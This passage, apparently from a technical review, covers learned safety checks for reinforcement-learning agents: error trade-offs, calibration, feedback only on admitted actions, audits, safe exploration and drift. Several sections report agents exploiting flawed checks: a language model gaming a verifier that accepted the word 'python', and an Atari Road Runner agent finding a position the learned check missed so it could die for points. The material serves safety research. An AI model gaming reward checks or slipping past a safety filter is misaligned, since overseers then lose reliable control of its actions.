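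### Overlap between safe and unsafe actions

A calibrated threshold controls A, but R depends on how well the check separates safe actions from unsafe ones. Luo and colleagues point out that even unlimited data cannot remove this problem. If some safe actions have the same scores as unsafe ones, the check has to treat them alike.

Mootz and colleagues measure the problem with a quantity they call overlap. They group similar situations and actions into cells and consider a check that makes one decision per cell. Suppose 100 safe and 10 unsafe actions fall into three cells.

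| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |

To admit no unsafe action, the check has to reject cells 2 and 3, including the 40 safe actions in them, so R is 40 percent. If the check may admit two of the ten unsafe actions, it needs to reject only cell 3, and R falls to 10 percent. Rejecting cell 2 therefore blocks two unsafe actions and 30 safe ones, which is worthwhile only if a false admission counts more than 15 times as much as a false rejection.

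The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one, which is 40 percent here. The proof that R cannot be lower is short. Let cell j contain a_j safe and b_j unsafe actions. A check that admits no unsafe action must reject every cell where b_j is at least 1, and it loses all a_j safe actions in each. Hence

R ≥ (sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of a_j over all cells) = overlap.

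Rejecting exactly those cells achieves this minimum.

The bound applies to the recorded data and to checks that make one decision per cell. A real classifier can distinguish between actions within a cell. The bound also depends on cell size, since the overlap would be zero if every action had its own cell. The bound is therefore useful mainly for comparing checks at the same resolution.

### A maze with a hidden block

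Mootz and colleagues used overlap and conformal calibration together to find out why some checks reject so many safe actions. In their simulation, a ball must reach a goal in a U-shaped maze, and a block sits in a random place in each episode. The ball's position and velocity are known directly, but the block appears only in the camera images. Each action consists of five pushes, and the fallback is to brake. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

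The ball's planner relies on a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next. The network compresses each observation into a list of numbers called a latent. A check that reads only this list cannot react to anything the compression leaves out. The researchers compared three designs:

- The first puts the check on top of the planner's own latent, which the world model learned without any safety labels.
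- In the second, the safety labels also enter the training of the world model, so the planner's representation and the check's are learned together.
- The third leaves the world model alone and gives the check a separate encoder, a second network trained only on the safety labels.

The data came from 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and about 17 percent of all actions were unsafe. The researchers used 1,600 episodes for training, 400 for choosing settings, 600 for calibration and 400 for testing. They trained the same kind of small classifier on each latent and calibrated it at δ = 0.02. To measure the overlap, they used 900 cells, with an average of about 107 training actions per cell.

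| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| R | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| A, all unsafe actions | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| A, unsafe actions caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

All three checks met the cap on unsafe admissions to within sampling error, but the separate encoder rejected about half as many safe actions as the others. It also ranked first by overlap, although that measure overestimated how many safe actions the other two would have to reject.

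The fourth row matters most for safety. The check on the planner's latent admits only 1.8 percent of all unsafe actions but 15.3 percent of those that are unsafe because of the block. Most unsafe actions involve the walls, and the check catches nearly all of these because it can judge them from the ball's position and velocity. The false admissions that the cap permits therefore mainly involve the block. The check meets the cap because the cap applies to the average over all unsafe actions, even though the check can hardly detect danger from the block.

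A further test confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The check on the planner's latent gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and admitting it in the other 116. The jointly trained version was correct on both scenes in 10 percent of the pairs, and the separate encoder in 86 percent.

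A designer could also calibrate on the block-caused actions alone and use the lower of the two thresholds. Each type of unsafe action would then have its own cap, if there were enough examples of each. But a check that cannot detect the block would have to reject many more actions everywhere to meet the cap on block-caused actions.

The next table shows how R changes with the cap. For reference, the first two columns show results for the same kind of classifier when it received only the ball's position and velocity, and when it received the full state, including the block's position.

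| δ | Position and velocity | Full state | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 84.0% | 60.0% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |
| 0.5% | 78.0% | 49.6% | 55.5% | 54.3% | 24.7% |
| 1% | 69.2% | 37.7% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 36.5% | 16.3% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 19.9% | 9.2% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
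| 20% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

If A equals the cap and u is 17 percent, tightening the cap from 2 to 1 percent adds about 22 false rejections per false admission prevented when the classifier uses the separate encoder, and about 50 when it uses the planner's latent. At a cap of 20 percent the three designs are practically equal, so a comparison at that level would have missed the difference. The classifier with the full state received the block's exact position but still rejected more safe actions than the separate encoder at every cap below 20 percent, so having the information is apparently not enough if a small classifier can't use it well.

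Finally, the researchers let the planner control the ball in 150 episodes. The goal was reachable in 109 of them. "Stopped" means that the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions.

| Check | Goals reached | Stopped | Episodes with a wall contact | Episodes with a block contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
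| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The first two columns of results count only the 109 episodes with a reachable goal. With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as with no check, and contacts fell from 48 to 7 percent of episodes. The other two checks allowed fewer contacts, 4 and 1 percent, but stopped most episodes before the ball reached the goal. Which check is better depends on how bad a contact is, and differences of a few percent are only a handful of episodes. For this test, the researchers gave the separate encoder a different classifier. It rejects 19.4 percent of safe actions in the recorded data, so the 16.1 percent above doesn't apply to the check used here.

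### From random actions to a learning agent

The 2 percent cap in this study applies to unsafe actions like those in the calibration data, which came from random pushes. A planner aims for the goal, so its unsafe proposals may differ, for example by cutting a corner too closely. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the cap to a planner's proposals for future work. Their planner also stayed the same throughout, whereas a learning agent keeps changing what it proposes. Neither the cap nor the measured R can therefore be assumed to hold during exploration.

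The check itself can also break exchangeability, because whenever it switches to the fallback, the system reaches states it would not otherwise have reached. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that its guarantee may fail because the switching during data collection can differ from that of the finished check.

One way to limit unsafe admissions is to widen the safety margin each time the agent's policy changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) treats a threshold as valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data. It adds an offset for the next policy, based on a bound on how far the scores can shift between the two policies.

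Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead limit how much the agent's policy can change. They start from a reference policy whose risk is already acceptable and cap the weight a new policy gives each action at a multiple of the reference policy's probability for that action. Suppose the reference policy accelerates 1 percent of the time and brakes otherwise, while the new policy accelerates half the time. A cap of ten times reduces the weight on acceleration to 10 percent and leaves braking at 50 percent. After the weights are rescaled to total 100 percent, the agent accelerates about 17 percent of the time.

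The method sets the cap using data recorded under earlier policies. If the constrained policy would choose an action five times as often as before, each recorded result of that action counts five times. The method starts with a very low cap and raises it while the weighted risk, plus an allowance for the next, unseen result, stays within the tolerance. Estimating the risk of many new policies and picking the least conservative one that looks safe would not work, because it would tend to select policies whose risk was underestimated by chance.

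This guarantee holds as the agent changes, but it limits the risk over all the actions the agent carries out, which is closer to uA than to A. It also requires known action probabilities and an environment that doesn't shift by itself. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights because they cannot calculate them exactly in practice. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of biomolecular design. Without the limit, the share of unusable sequences rose above 80 percent. Tolerances above 60 percent gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such high tolerances would be unacceptable for a cart that can fall on someone, but in this experiment an unusable sequence only wasted an attempt.

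### Adjusting the threshold online

Adaptive conformal inference changes the threshold as errors occur, so it does not need to assume exchangeability. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies it to a check with a learned safety value, where higher means safer. The check admits the task controller's action if its value minus a margin is high enough. One step later, the program uses the new observation to recalculate the value of the action it carried out. If the first estimate exceeded the recalculated value by more than the margin, the step counts as an error.

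The margin comes from the past overestimates. If the working error level is α_t, the margin is large enough to cover a share 1 − α_t of them. After every step the program updates the level by

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers the level by 0.04 and widens the margin, while a step without an error raises the level by 0.01. Four correct steps therefore cancel one error, which keeps the long-run rate near one in five. If errors push the level close to zero, the margin becomes infinite and the fallback takes over.

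The average error rate over T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (Tλ),

where α₁ is the starting level. Starting at 0.2, that is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, so it survives a changing agent.

However, the quantity it bounds is far from A. It is an average over all steps, including those under the fallback, rather than over unsafe proposals. A check can therefore do well on it, as on accuracy, while admitting every unsafe action, as long as such actions are rare. An error also means that the learned value fell further than expected, not that a failure occurred in the environment. If the learned function wrongly rates a dangerous place as safe both before and after the step, the program records no error. Because the limit applies in the long run, errors can cluster at the start. Huriot and colleagues also state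 the limit for the task controller's steps alone, but their proof covers only the average over all steps. If the fallback were in control half the time, an overall error rate of 20 percent could mean errors on 40 percent of the task controller's steps.

The experiments compared the method with a fixed threshold on a simulated car that steers towards a goal past two obstacles. In three of the four conditions, random disturbances changed the speed, the steering or both. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps. A step counted as unsafe if the learned safety value was below a set limit, whether or not the car hit anything.

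| Disturbance | Unsafe steps, no check | Unsafe steps, fixed | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Fallback steps, fixed | Fallback steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

In every condition, the adaptive check did better but also used the fallback more often. A stricter fixed threshold might have done just as well, but the comparison includes only one fixed threshold.

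The second test is more convincing on this point. In it, a simulated car with two driven wheels had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as possible among fixed and movable obstacles. The results are averages over 25 runs.

| Check | Unsafe steps | Fallback steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
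| Adaptive, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.3 | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

Here the adaptive check used the fallback about as often as the fixed one but had far fewer unsafe steps, so it apparently intervened at better moments. Huriot and colleagues stress that the adaptive check reached at most about 30 percent fewer goals than the fixed threshold. Both reached roughly four fifths fewer goals than the controllers did with no check. The task controllers did not learn during either test, so the results don't show how the margin would behave while an agent was adapting to the check.

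## Rejected actions have no observed outcome

The training record shows an action's outcome only if the check admits the action and the cart carries it out. If the check rejects the action, the record shows only the outcome of the fallback. In the running example, the check made 9,900 false rejections and 980 correct ones. The cart braked and did not fall in all 10,880 cases, so they look the same in the record.

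Suppose the designer knows that 20 of the 89,120 admitted actions were unsafe, but not how many of the 10,880 rejected actions were. If all the rejected actions were safe, A is 100 percent, because the check admitted every unsafe action, and R is 10.9 percent. If they were all unsafe, A is 20/10,900, or 0.18 percent, and R is 0. The observed outcomes therefore put a useful limit on R but almost none on A, even though false admissions are the errors that the designer can see.

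If the check learns from this record, it corrects false admissions but not false rejections. Suppose it rejects any action with an estimated risk of 1 percent or more. If it estimates a risk of 0.5 percent for an action that actually fails 10 percent of the time, it admits the action, and a failure soon reveals the error. If it estimates 5 percent for an action that fails 0.1 percent of the time, it rejects every attempt and never gets the evidence that would lower the estimate. Good results from similar, admitted actions may lower it, but only if the check generalises correctly from them.

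Judges who decide on bail have the same problem, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) explains, because they learn whether a defendant reoffends only if they release that person. The paper calls training only on accepted cases naive, and also uses what is known about the rejected ones. For a safety check, this means storing the state, proposed action and risk score of every rejection. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) similarly describes a learner that may decline to predict and keeps every case in its history without a label, so that missing labels do not determine which cases the history contains. That learner sees the truth after every prediction, so it observes all its mistakes, whereas a safety check never observes a false rejection.

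The outcome of an admitted action can also mislead. As in the earlier cart examples, a false admission may go unnoticed because the fall comes after the period recorded for that action, or because the agent brakes in time by itself. Running the fallback immediately after the admitted action would test the admission directly, but it interrupts the agent and, if the action was unsafe, causes the failure that the check was meant to prevent.

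### The apple-tasting problem

In *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long study a learner that gets feedback only on what it accepts. In the usual illustration, the learner looks at apples one at a time and decides whether to taste each one, and it finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. Tasting corresponds to admitting an action.

Later papers use this same feedback but differ on what counts as a mistake. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) consider a learner that wants to eat good apples. In *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021), the taster works in a packing plant and wants to find bad apples, since the plant can't sell a bitten apple. Both papers treat tasting as the positive prediction.

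| | Mistake made by tasting | Mistake made by not tasting (no feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues | Tastes a rotten apple | Discards a good apple |
| Grant and Leslie | Wastes a good apple | Sells a bad apple |
| Safety check | Admits an unsafe action | Rejects a safe action |

A safety check matches the first row, so a false positive in Raman and colleagues' paper is a false admission. In the second row, the opposite error is worse. Grant and Leslie's examples include a bank that learns whether a card payment is fraudulent only by investigating it. Investigating a genuine payment costs the bank a little, and missing a fraudulent one can cost it far more, so the bank can afford to explore. For a safety check, exploring causes the worse error.

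The classic result, which Raman and colleagues restate and prove, limits the expected number of mistakes to

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋),

where T is the number of apples. The proof starts with a learner that makes at most M₊ false admissions and M₋ false rejections when someone reveals the truth about every apple. A second learner copies its decisions, with one change. Whenever the original would discard an apple, the copy tastes it anyway with probability p = √(M₋/T). The original then learns only from the apples that the copy tastes. The mistakes come from three places:

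- The original wrongly decides to taste at most M₊ rotten apples.
- The original has at most M₋ false rejections to learn from, but it learns from one only when a random tasting happens to pick that apple. This takes 1/p wrongly rejected apples on average, and the copy discards all but the last. The total is at most M₋(1/p − 1), which equals √(T·M₋) − M₋.
- Random tasting picks at most pT apples on average, which equals √(T·M₋), and at worst they are all rotten.

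With 100,000 apples, M₊ = 20 and M₋ = 10, the copy tastes 1 percent of the apples that the original would discard. The limit is 2,020 mistakes, nearly all of them from random tasting and from waiting for it to find errors. With ten times as many apples, that part of the limit grows only by a factor of about 3.2, so the limit falls as a share of all apples. The result assumes that every label is correct and that one of the rules the learner considers is exactly right.

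### Why random tasting is too dangerous

The bound treats admitting an unsafe action and rejecting a safe one as equally bad. If the cart's check admitted 1 percent of its 10,880 rejections at random, about 99 more safe actions and 10 more unsafe ones would go ahead. R, the share of safe actions rejected, would fall from 10 to 9.9 percent, while A, the share of unsafe actions admitted, would rise from 2 to about 3 percent.

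A can't fall below the probability of random tasting, however good the check becomes. The million-step run described earlier needed an A of one in a million, so its tasting probability could be no higher than that. With about 108,800 rejections in the run, the agent would most likely not taste any rejected action.

The problem remains even if the two errors have different weights. If a false admission counts 99 times as much as a false rejection, the best tasting probability in the example above falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The limit on random tastings drops from 1,000 to about 100, but the limit on false rejections rises from 990 to about 9,940.

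A better learner can sometimes make fewer mistakes. Raman and colleagues show that, depending on which rules might be true, the unavoidable number of mistakes stays constant, grows with √T or grows in proportion to T. If exactly one kind of apple is rotten, the learner can taste everything until it finds that kind, and it makes only one mistake. If exactly one kind out of infinitely many is good, the number of mistakes grows with √T. Even the first case is dangerous for a safety check, because the one mistake is a false admission.

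An exploring agent also has some choice over what it tries next. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose the order of the apples and find that the number of mistakes can grow at four possible rates, one of them at most logarithmic. But by their criterion, mistakes still grow roughly with the square root of the number of apples when only one kind is good, because the learner has no information about which kind that is.

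A learner that refuses to risk tasting a rotten apple can taste only apples that every remaining candidate rule classifies as good. Because all the rules predict the same result, tasting these apples can't eliminate any of them. For the same reason, a safety check that learns only from yes-or-no outcomes can't reduce its false rejections without risking a false admission. To avoid that risk, it needs labels from another source or measurements of how close an action came to being unsafe.

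### Replaying and auditing rejected actions

If the agent trains in a simulator, the designer can save the state at each rejection, restore it later, and run the rejected action followed by the fallback. One replay gives the exact label if the system is deterministic and the saved state includes everything that affects the result. If outcomes are random, each rejection needs many replays. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 replays without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 percent.

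A simulator only approximates a real robot. The designer can compare its predictions with the outcomes of admitted actions, but rejected actions have no outcomes to compare. If the real brakes are weaker at high speed than the simulated ones, and the check never admits high speeds, replaying rejected actions in the simulator will wrongly label some dangerous actions as safe.

People can instead review a random sample of the rejections. Suppose reviewers examine 200 of the 10,880 and judge 182 of them, or 91 percent, to be safe. The estimated number of false rejections is 0.91 × 10,880 ≈ 9,900. An approximate 95 percent interval for the share is

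0.91 ± 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 200) ≈ 0.91 ± 0.04,

or between about 9,470 and 10,330 false rejections. If the designer knows which admitted actions were unsafe, R is between 9.6 and 10.4 percent. The audit also gives an estimate of A, because the other rejected actions were unsafe. This estimate is 2 percent, but the interval runs from 1.4 to 3.5 percent, because it depends on only 18 actions in the sample.

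These intervals assume that the reviewers are always right. Let e_S be the share of safe actions that they call unsafe, and e_U the share of unsafe actions that they call safe. If they judge a share q of the sample to be safe, the true share is about

(q − e_U) / (1 − e_S − e_U).

The table applies this correction to the same audit, with 182 of 200 judged safe.

| Reviewers' errors | False rejections | R | A |
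|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| Call 5% of unsafe actions safe | 9,850 | 10.0% | 1.9% |
| Call 5% of safe actions unsafe | 10,420 | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| Call 9% of safe actions unsafe | 10,880 | 10.9% | 100% |

R barely changes, but A depends heavily on how often the reviewers are too cautious. In the last row, the check caught no unsafe actions, and all 18 "unsafe" actions in the sample were reviewers' mistakes. Reviewing more actions narrows the interval but doesn't correct this error. The designer can measure the error by mixing admitted actions with known outcomes into the sample and hiding the check's verdicts from the reviewers. However, only 20 of the admitted actions were unsafe, and reviewers may find admitted actions easier to judge than rejected ones.

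### Asking about the most informative actions

Most actions in a random audit are easy to classify. To improve the check rather than measure it, it is better to choose which actions to ask a person about. Suppose the cart is moving at speed 5 and the check has to learn how many free cells the cart needs to speed up safely, given that 40 cells are enough and 8 are not. If a person is asked about 24, 16, 20, 22 and 21 cells in turn, the answers are safe, unsafe, unsafe, safe and safe, so the cart needs at least 21 cells. Trying the same distances with the cart would have put it past recovery twice, at 16 and 20 cells.

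*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. In its running example, a cleaning robot asks its owner between cleaning sessions whether an action was safe in a state it has visited. The paper's algorithm, SABRE, keeps every safety rule that fits the answers so far. It allows an action only if the action is safe under all these rules, and otherwise uses a policy known to be safe, such as not moving. During exploration, SABRE rewards the agent for reaching states where the rules classify an action differently, and then asks about those actions.

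The limit on questions grows much more slowly than the limit on episodes. If the final policy may fall short of the best safe one by at most ε, the limit on questions grows with log(1/ε), while the limit on episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε. In a small simulated test with 7,000 episodes, repeated five times, the agent took no unsafe actions and asked about 0.2 percent of the state–action pairs it encountered. Its final reward was close to that of a standard algorithm without safety restrictions, which took many unsafe actions.

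The test suited the method because the true safety rule was one of SABRE's candidate rules. Bennett and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and say that the guarantee no longer holds if the true rule is not among the candidates. The method also relies on correct answers. If the person in the cart example wrongly answered "safe" for 20 cells, the check would discard the correct rule and later admit an acceleration that ends in a fall. The designer also cannot use the answers to estimate R, because SABRE selects disputed actions for the person to judge instead of sampling actions at random.

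### Expanding a set of safe states

Another approach gets more information from the actions that the check already admits. When a rover measures a slope of 20 degrees and the limit is 29, the measurement shows both that the slope is safe and that it is 9 degrees below the limit. If slopes change gradually, the ground nearby must be safe too.

SafeOpt, an earlier algorithm, uses this idea to choose experiments. It puts a confidence interval around the unknown safety value of each option and tries only those that are safe with high probability. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, point out that SafeOpt can jump to any option it has certified, whereas an agent has to travel there. Their own method, from September 2026, therefore adds a state to its safe set only if

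1. the lower confidence bound l at some state already in the set, minus L times the distance to the new state, is at least the safety limit h;
2. the agent can enter the new state in one step from the existing set and later return to it through certified states.

L is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance. Suppose the slope at a rover's current position is at least 7 degrees below the safe limit and changes by at most 3 degrees per cell. A cell two steps away is then at least 1 degree below the limit and meets the first condition, but a cell three steps away might be 2 degrees too steep.

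The proof that the agent stays safe is an induction. The initial set is safe by assumption. If the set is safe so far, and g is the true safety value, then any new state at distance d satisfies

g(new) ≥ g(old) − L·d ≥ l(old) − L·d ≥ h.

The first step uses the limit on how fast the safety value changes, the second uses the confidence bound, and the third uses the rule for adding states. The agent moves only within the set, so it never enters an unsafe state as long as the confidence bounds hold. Murali and colleagues construct the bounds so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they hold for all states and times simultaneously. With δ = 0.05, the chance of any violation in the entire run is at most 5 percent, which is a much stronger guarantee than a 5 percent limit on A.

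The proof also requires a known safe starting set, a known L, measurement noise that averages to zero and rarely takes extreme values, and an agent that knows exactly where each action leads. If slopes could actually change by 5 degrees per cell, the cell two steps away in the example might be 3 degrees too steep, and the method would still certify it as safe. Abrupt hazards, such as the edge of the cart's platform, also violate the assumed limit on change unless the safety value changes gradually, as the distance to the edge does.

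At the start, the check rejects every action that leads out of the initial set, so R can be very high. The agent then looks for certified states with uncertified but possibly safe neighbours, and takes measurements at the one it is most uncertain about. As the lower bounds rise, the certified set grows and false rejections become rarer, and the agent never has to try an uncertified action.

Murali and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one based on Gaussian processes, statistical models whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. On a random grid of 400 cells, neither method caused a violation, and they found similar rewards. The second test used Mars terrain data on a 40-by-40 grid in which a sixth of the cells were too steep.

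| | New method | Gaussian-process method |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Computing time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |

The number 1,979 can't be a count of different cells, because the grid has only 1,600, of which about 1,330 are safe. So the claim that the new method found nearly three times as many safe states is doubtful. The older method's count is possible, and it means about half of the safe cells remained uncertified. That method stops expanding the certified area early, once the best route appears to lie inside it, so some of those false rejections may have done little harm.

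The new method computes faster but needs more steps to expand its set, as Murali and colleagues acknowledge. On a real rover, the extra steps could easily outweigh the savings in computing time.

Some false rejections are permanent. The method never reaches a safe area surrounded by unsafe ground, or a crater that the rover could enter safely but not leave. It may also stop short of the true boundary. Its estimate for a cell averages measurements from within a distance λ, where safety values can differ from the cell's own by up to Lλ. More data doesn't remove this uncertainty. With L at 3 degrees per cell and λ at one cell, the lower bound stays at least 3 degrees below the estimate. Certifying a neighbouring cell requires another 3 degrees of margin, so even if the estimate is exactly right, a cell with less than 6 degrees to spare can't certify its neighbour. A designer who sets L too high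 to be cautious widens these margins, and the method may then reject a narrow safe passage and never reach anything beyond it.

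## How error rates change as the agent learns

A safety check can become much less reliable without changing at all. Its false admission rate, A, is an average over the unsafe actions that the agent currently proposes, and a learning agent keeps changing its proposals. Suppose the unsafe proposals fall into several types. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each type, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the fractions of each type that the check admits, then

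A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Suppose a check admits 1 percent of the unsafe actions that resemble its training examples and 50 percent of the unfamiliar ones. When 1 percent of the unsafe actions the agent proposes are unfamiliar, the false-admission rate A is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49 percent. If the unfamiliar share grows to half, A rises to 25.5 percent.

That rise can come with fewer false admissions or with more, depending on how many unsafe actions the agent still proposes.

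| Per 100,000 proposals | Early in training | Later, old dangers mostly gone | Later, new dangers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe actions | 990 | 10 | 50 |
| Unfamiliar unsafe actions | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Unsafe share of proposals (u) | 1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| A | 1.49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Expected false admissions | 14.9 | 5.1 | 25.5 |

In the middle case, the agent has stopped proposing most of the actions that the check used to catch. In the last case, it proposes a tenth as many unsafe actions as at the start, but the check lets through 70 percent more unsafe actions than before. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which studies a learned judge of harmful text, calls the first pattern concentration and the second escape. Telling them apart requires both A and the product uA.

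R shifts in the same way. If a check rejects 5 percent of slow, safe actions and 40 percent of fast, safe ones, R is 8.5 percent when a tenth of the cart's safe proposals are fast and 22.5 percent when half of them are.

Learned checks often overestimate safety in unfamiliar situations. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the training data never showed a robot entering one failure region. When the robot headed there, the learned world model predicted that it would jump to a safe place, so the safety estimate was too high. More data of the same kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues this for models that score a language model's outputs. If the scorer can't represent the true scores exactly, even unlimited data from the first policy gives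 the best fit only for that policy.

If a check is right about every action, its error rates stay at zero as the agent learns. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter with strict guarantees kept the system safe throughout training, whatever actions the policy proposed.

### Drift and reward-driven search

An agent's proposals can change for reasons unrelated to the check's mistakes. A cart that learns to drive faster reaches new combinations of speed and distance, and the check happens to misjudge some of them. This ordinary drift can also lead the agent away from situations the check misjudges.

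Reward-driven search is more dangerous, because the agent learns to repeat falsely admitted actions that earn reward. Suppose one such action makes up one in 100,000 proposals, and each policy update raises its odds by 10 percent. After 50 updates it makes up about 0.1 percent of proposals, and after 100 updates about 12 percent. A designer who tested the check only in the first half of this run would rarely see the action.

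Studies of language models provide good evidence for this process. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. In one set of controlled arithmetic tasks, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". After training with this checker, the model solved 0.6 percent of problems on a single attempt, compared with 85.6 percent after training with a correct one. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trick brought and how often the model used it at the start. The model did not exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time.

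In another reviewed study, however, software tests accepted some wrong programs, but the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not increase over 800 training steps. These checkers also differ from a safety check because their verdict is the reward, so the agent is rewarded for every wrong acceptance. An agent behind a safety check benefits from a false admission only if the environment rewards the action or the agent avoids a penalty for rejection. Both conditions held in the best-known experiment on this problem.

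### The human-intervention study of 2017

Saunders and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn an Atari game without a single catastrophe. The agent received a penalty whenever an action was blocked, first by a person and later by a network trained on that person's decisions. One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four hours and blocked a new agent's catastrophic actions. The researchers then paused the game, trained the network and chose a threshold meant to avoid missed catastrophes. With the network as the safety check, the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

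The fallback for a rejected action differed between the games. In Pong, where the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, the check replaced the action with "up". In Space Invaders, where the agent was not allowed to shoot its own barriers, the check kept the movement and removed the shot. In Road Runner, where the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, the agent had to choose again. The check never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so one option always remained, even if it was dangerous too.

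The check prevented every catastrophe in Pong, and the agent mastered the game. The check also worked for agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This was a strong test because that agent proposed very different actions from the agent that produced the training data. But the forbidden zone in Pong is easy to recognise, so there were few unfamiliar ways of entering it.

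Space Invaders also had no catastrophes, but only after the researchers fixed a problem with the data. The agent starts on the left. Once the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier for many episodes and never went under the other two, so the check would have been trained on only one of the three barriers. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples from all three would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right, and returned to the normal starting position after the human phase.

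The method did worse in Road Runner, where a well-timed death earned the agent extra points. An early version of the check blocked the usual way of doing this, so deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames the death rate rose sharply because the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The researchers presume that the check failed because this position looks so different from other positions. In preliminary experiments, agents had found other weaknesses in an even earlier version.

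The rewards help distinguish search from drift here. The death rate spiked briefly several times before frame 16 million, but the reward fell during those spikes, so the agent was not gaining reward from these earlier misses.

Correcting the labels and retraining the check cut deaths to 0.0001 per frame, against 0.005 without oversight. That is about 50 times fewer deaths, but still 100 in a million frames. The correction added no new frames, so at least part of the failure came from the check misjudging familiar situations, not only unfamiliar ones.

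In a short 2018 conference version, Saunders and colleagues reported results only for Pong and Space Invaders, the two games in which no catastrophe occurred. Someone who read only that version would think the method worked better than it did.

### Attempted catastrophes

The Road Runner death rate, like any count of violations, depends on both the agent's behaviour and the check's errors. Twenty deaths could come from 1,000 attempts with an A of 2 percent, or from 100 attempts with an A of 20 percent. Counting all attempts, including those the check stops, separates these two effects.

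Saunders and colleagues noticed the forgetting described earlier because they counted the catastrophic actions their Pong agent attempted. Late in training, it still attempted one about once in 100,000 frames. The number of actual catastrophes was zero, as it would also have been if the agent had stopped attempting them.

Counting attempts also shows how much evidence a clean record provides. At one attempt per 100,000 frames, ten million frames contain about 100 attempts. If the check stops all of them, the rule of three puts the upper limit on A at about 3 percent, so the record is much weaker evidence than "no catastrophes in ten million frames" suggests.

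Counting the unsafe actions an agent proposes requires a more reliable measure than the check's own rejections, which include some safe actions and leave out the unsafe ones it admitted. In Pong, the paddle's position determines whether each action counts as unsafe. Where no such rule exists, the designer lacks the outcomes of rejected actions because the agent never carried them out.

### The cost of labels

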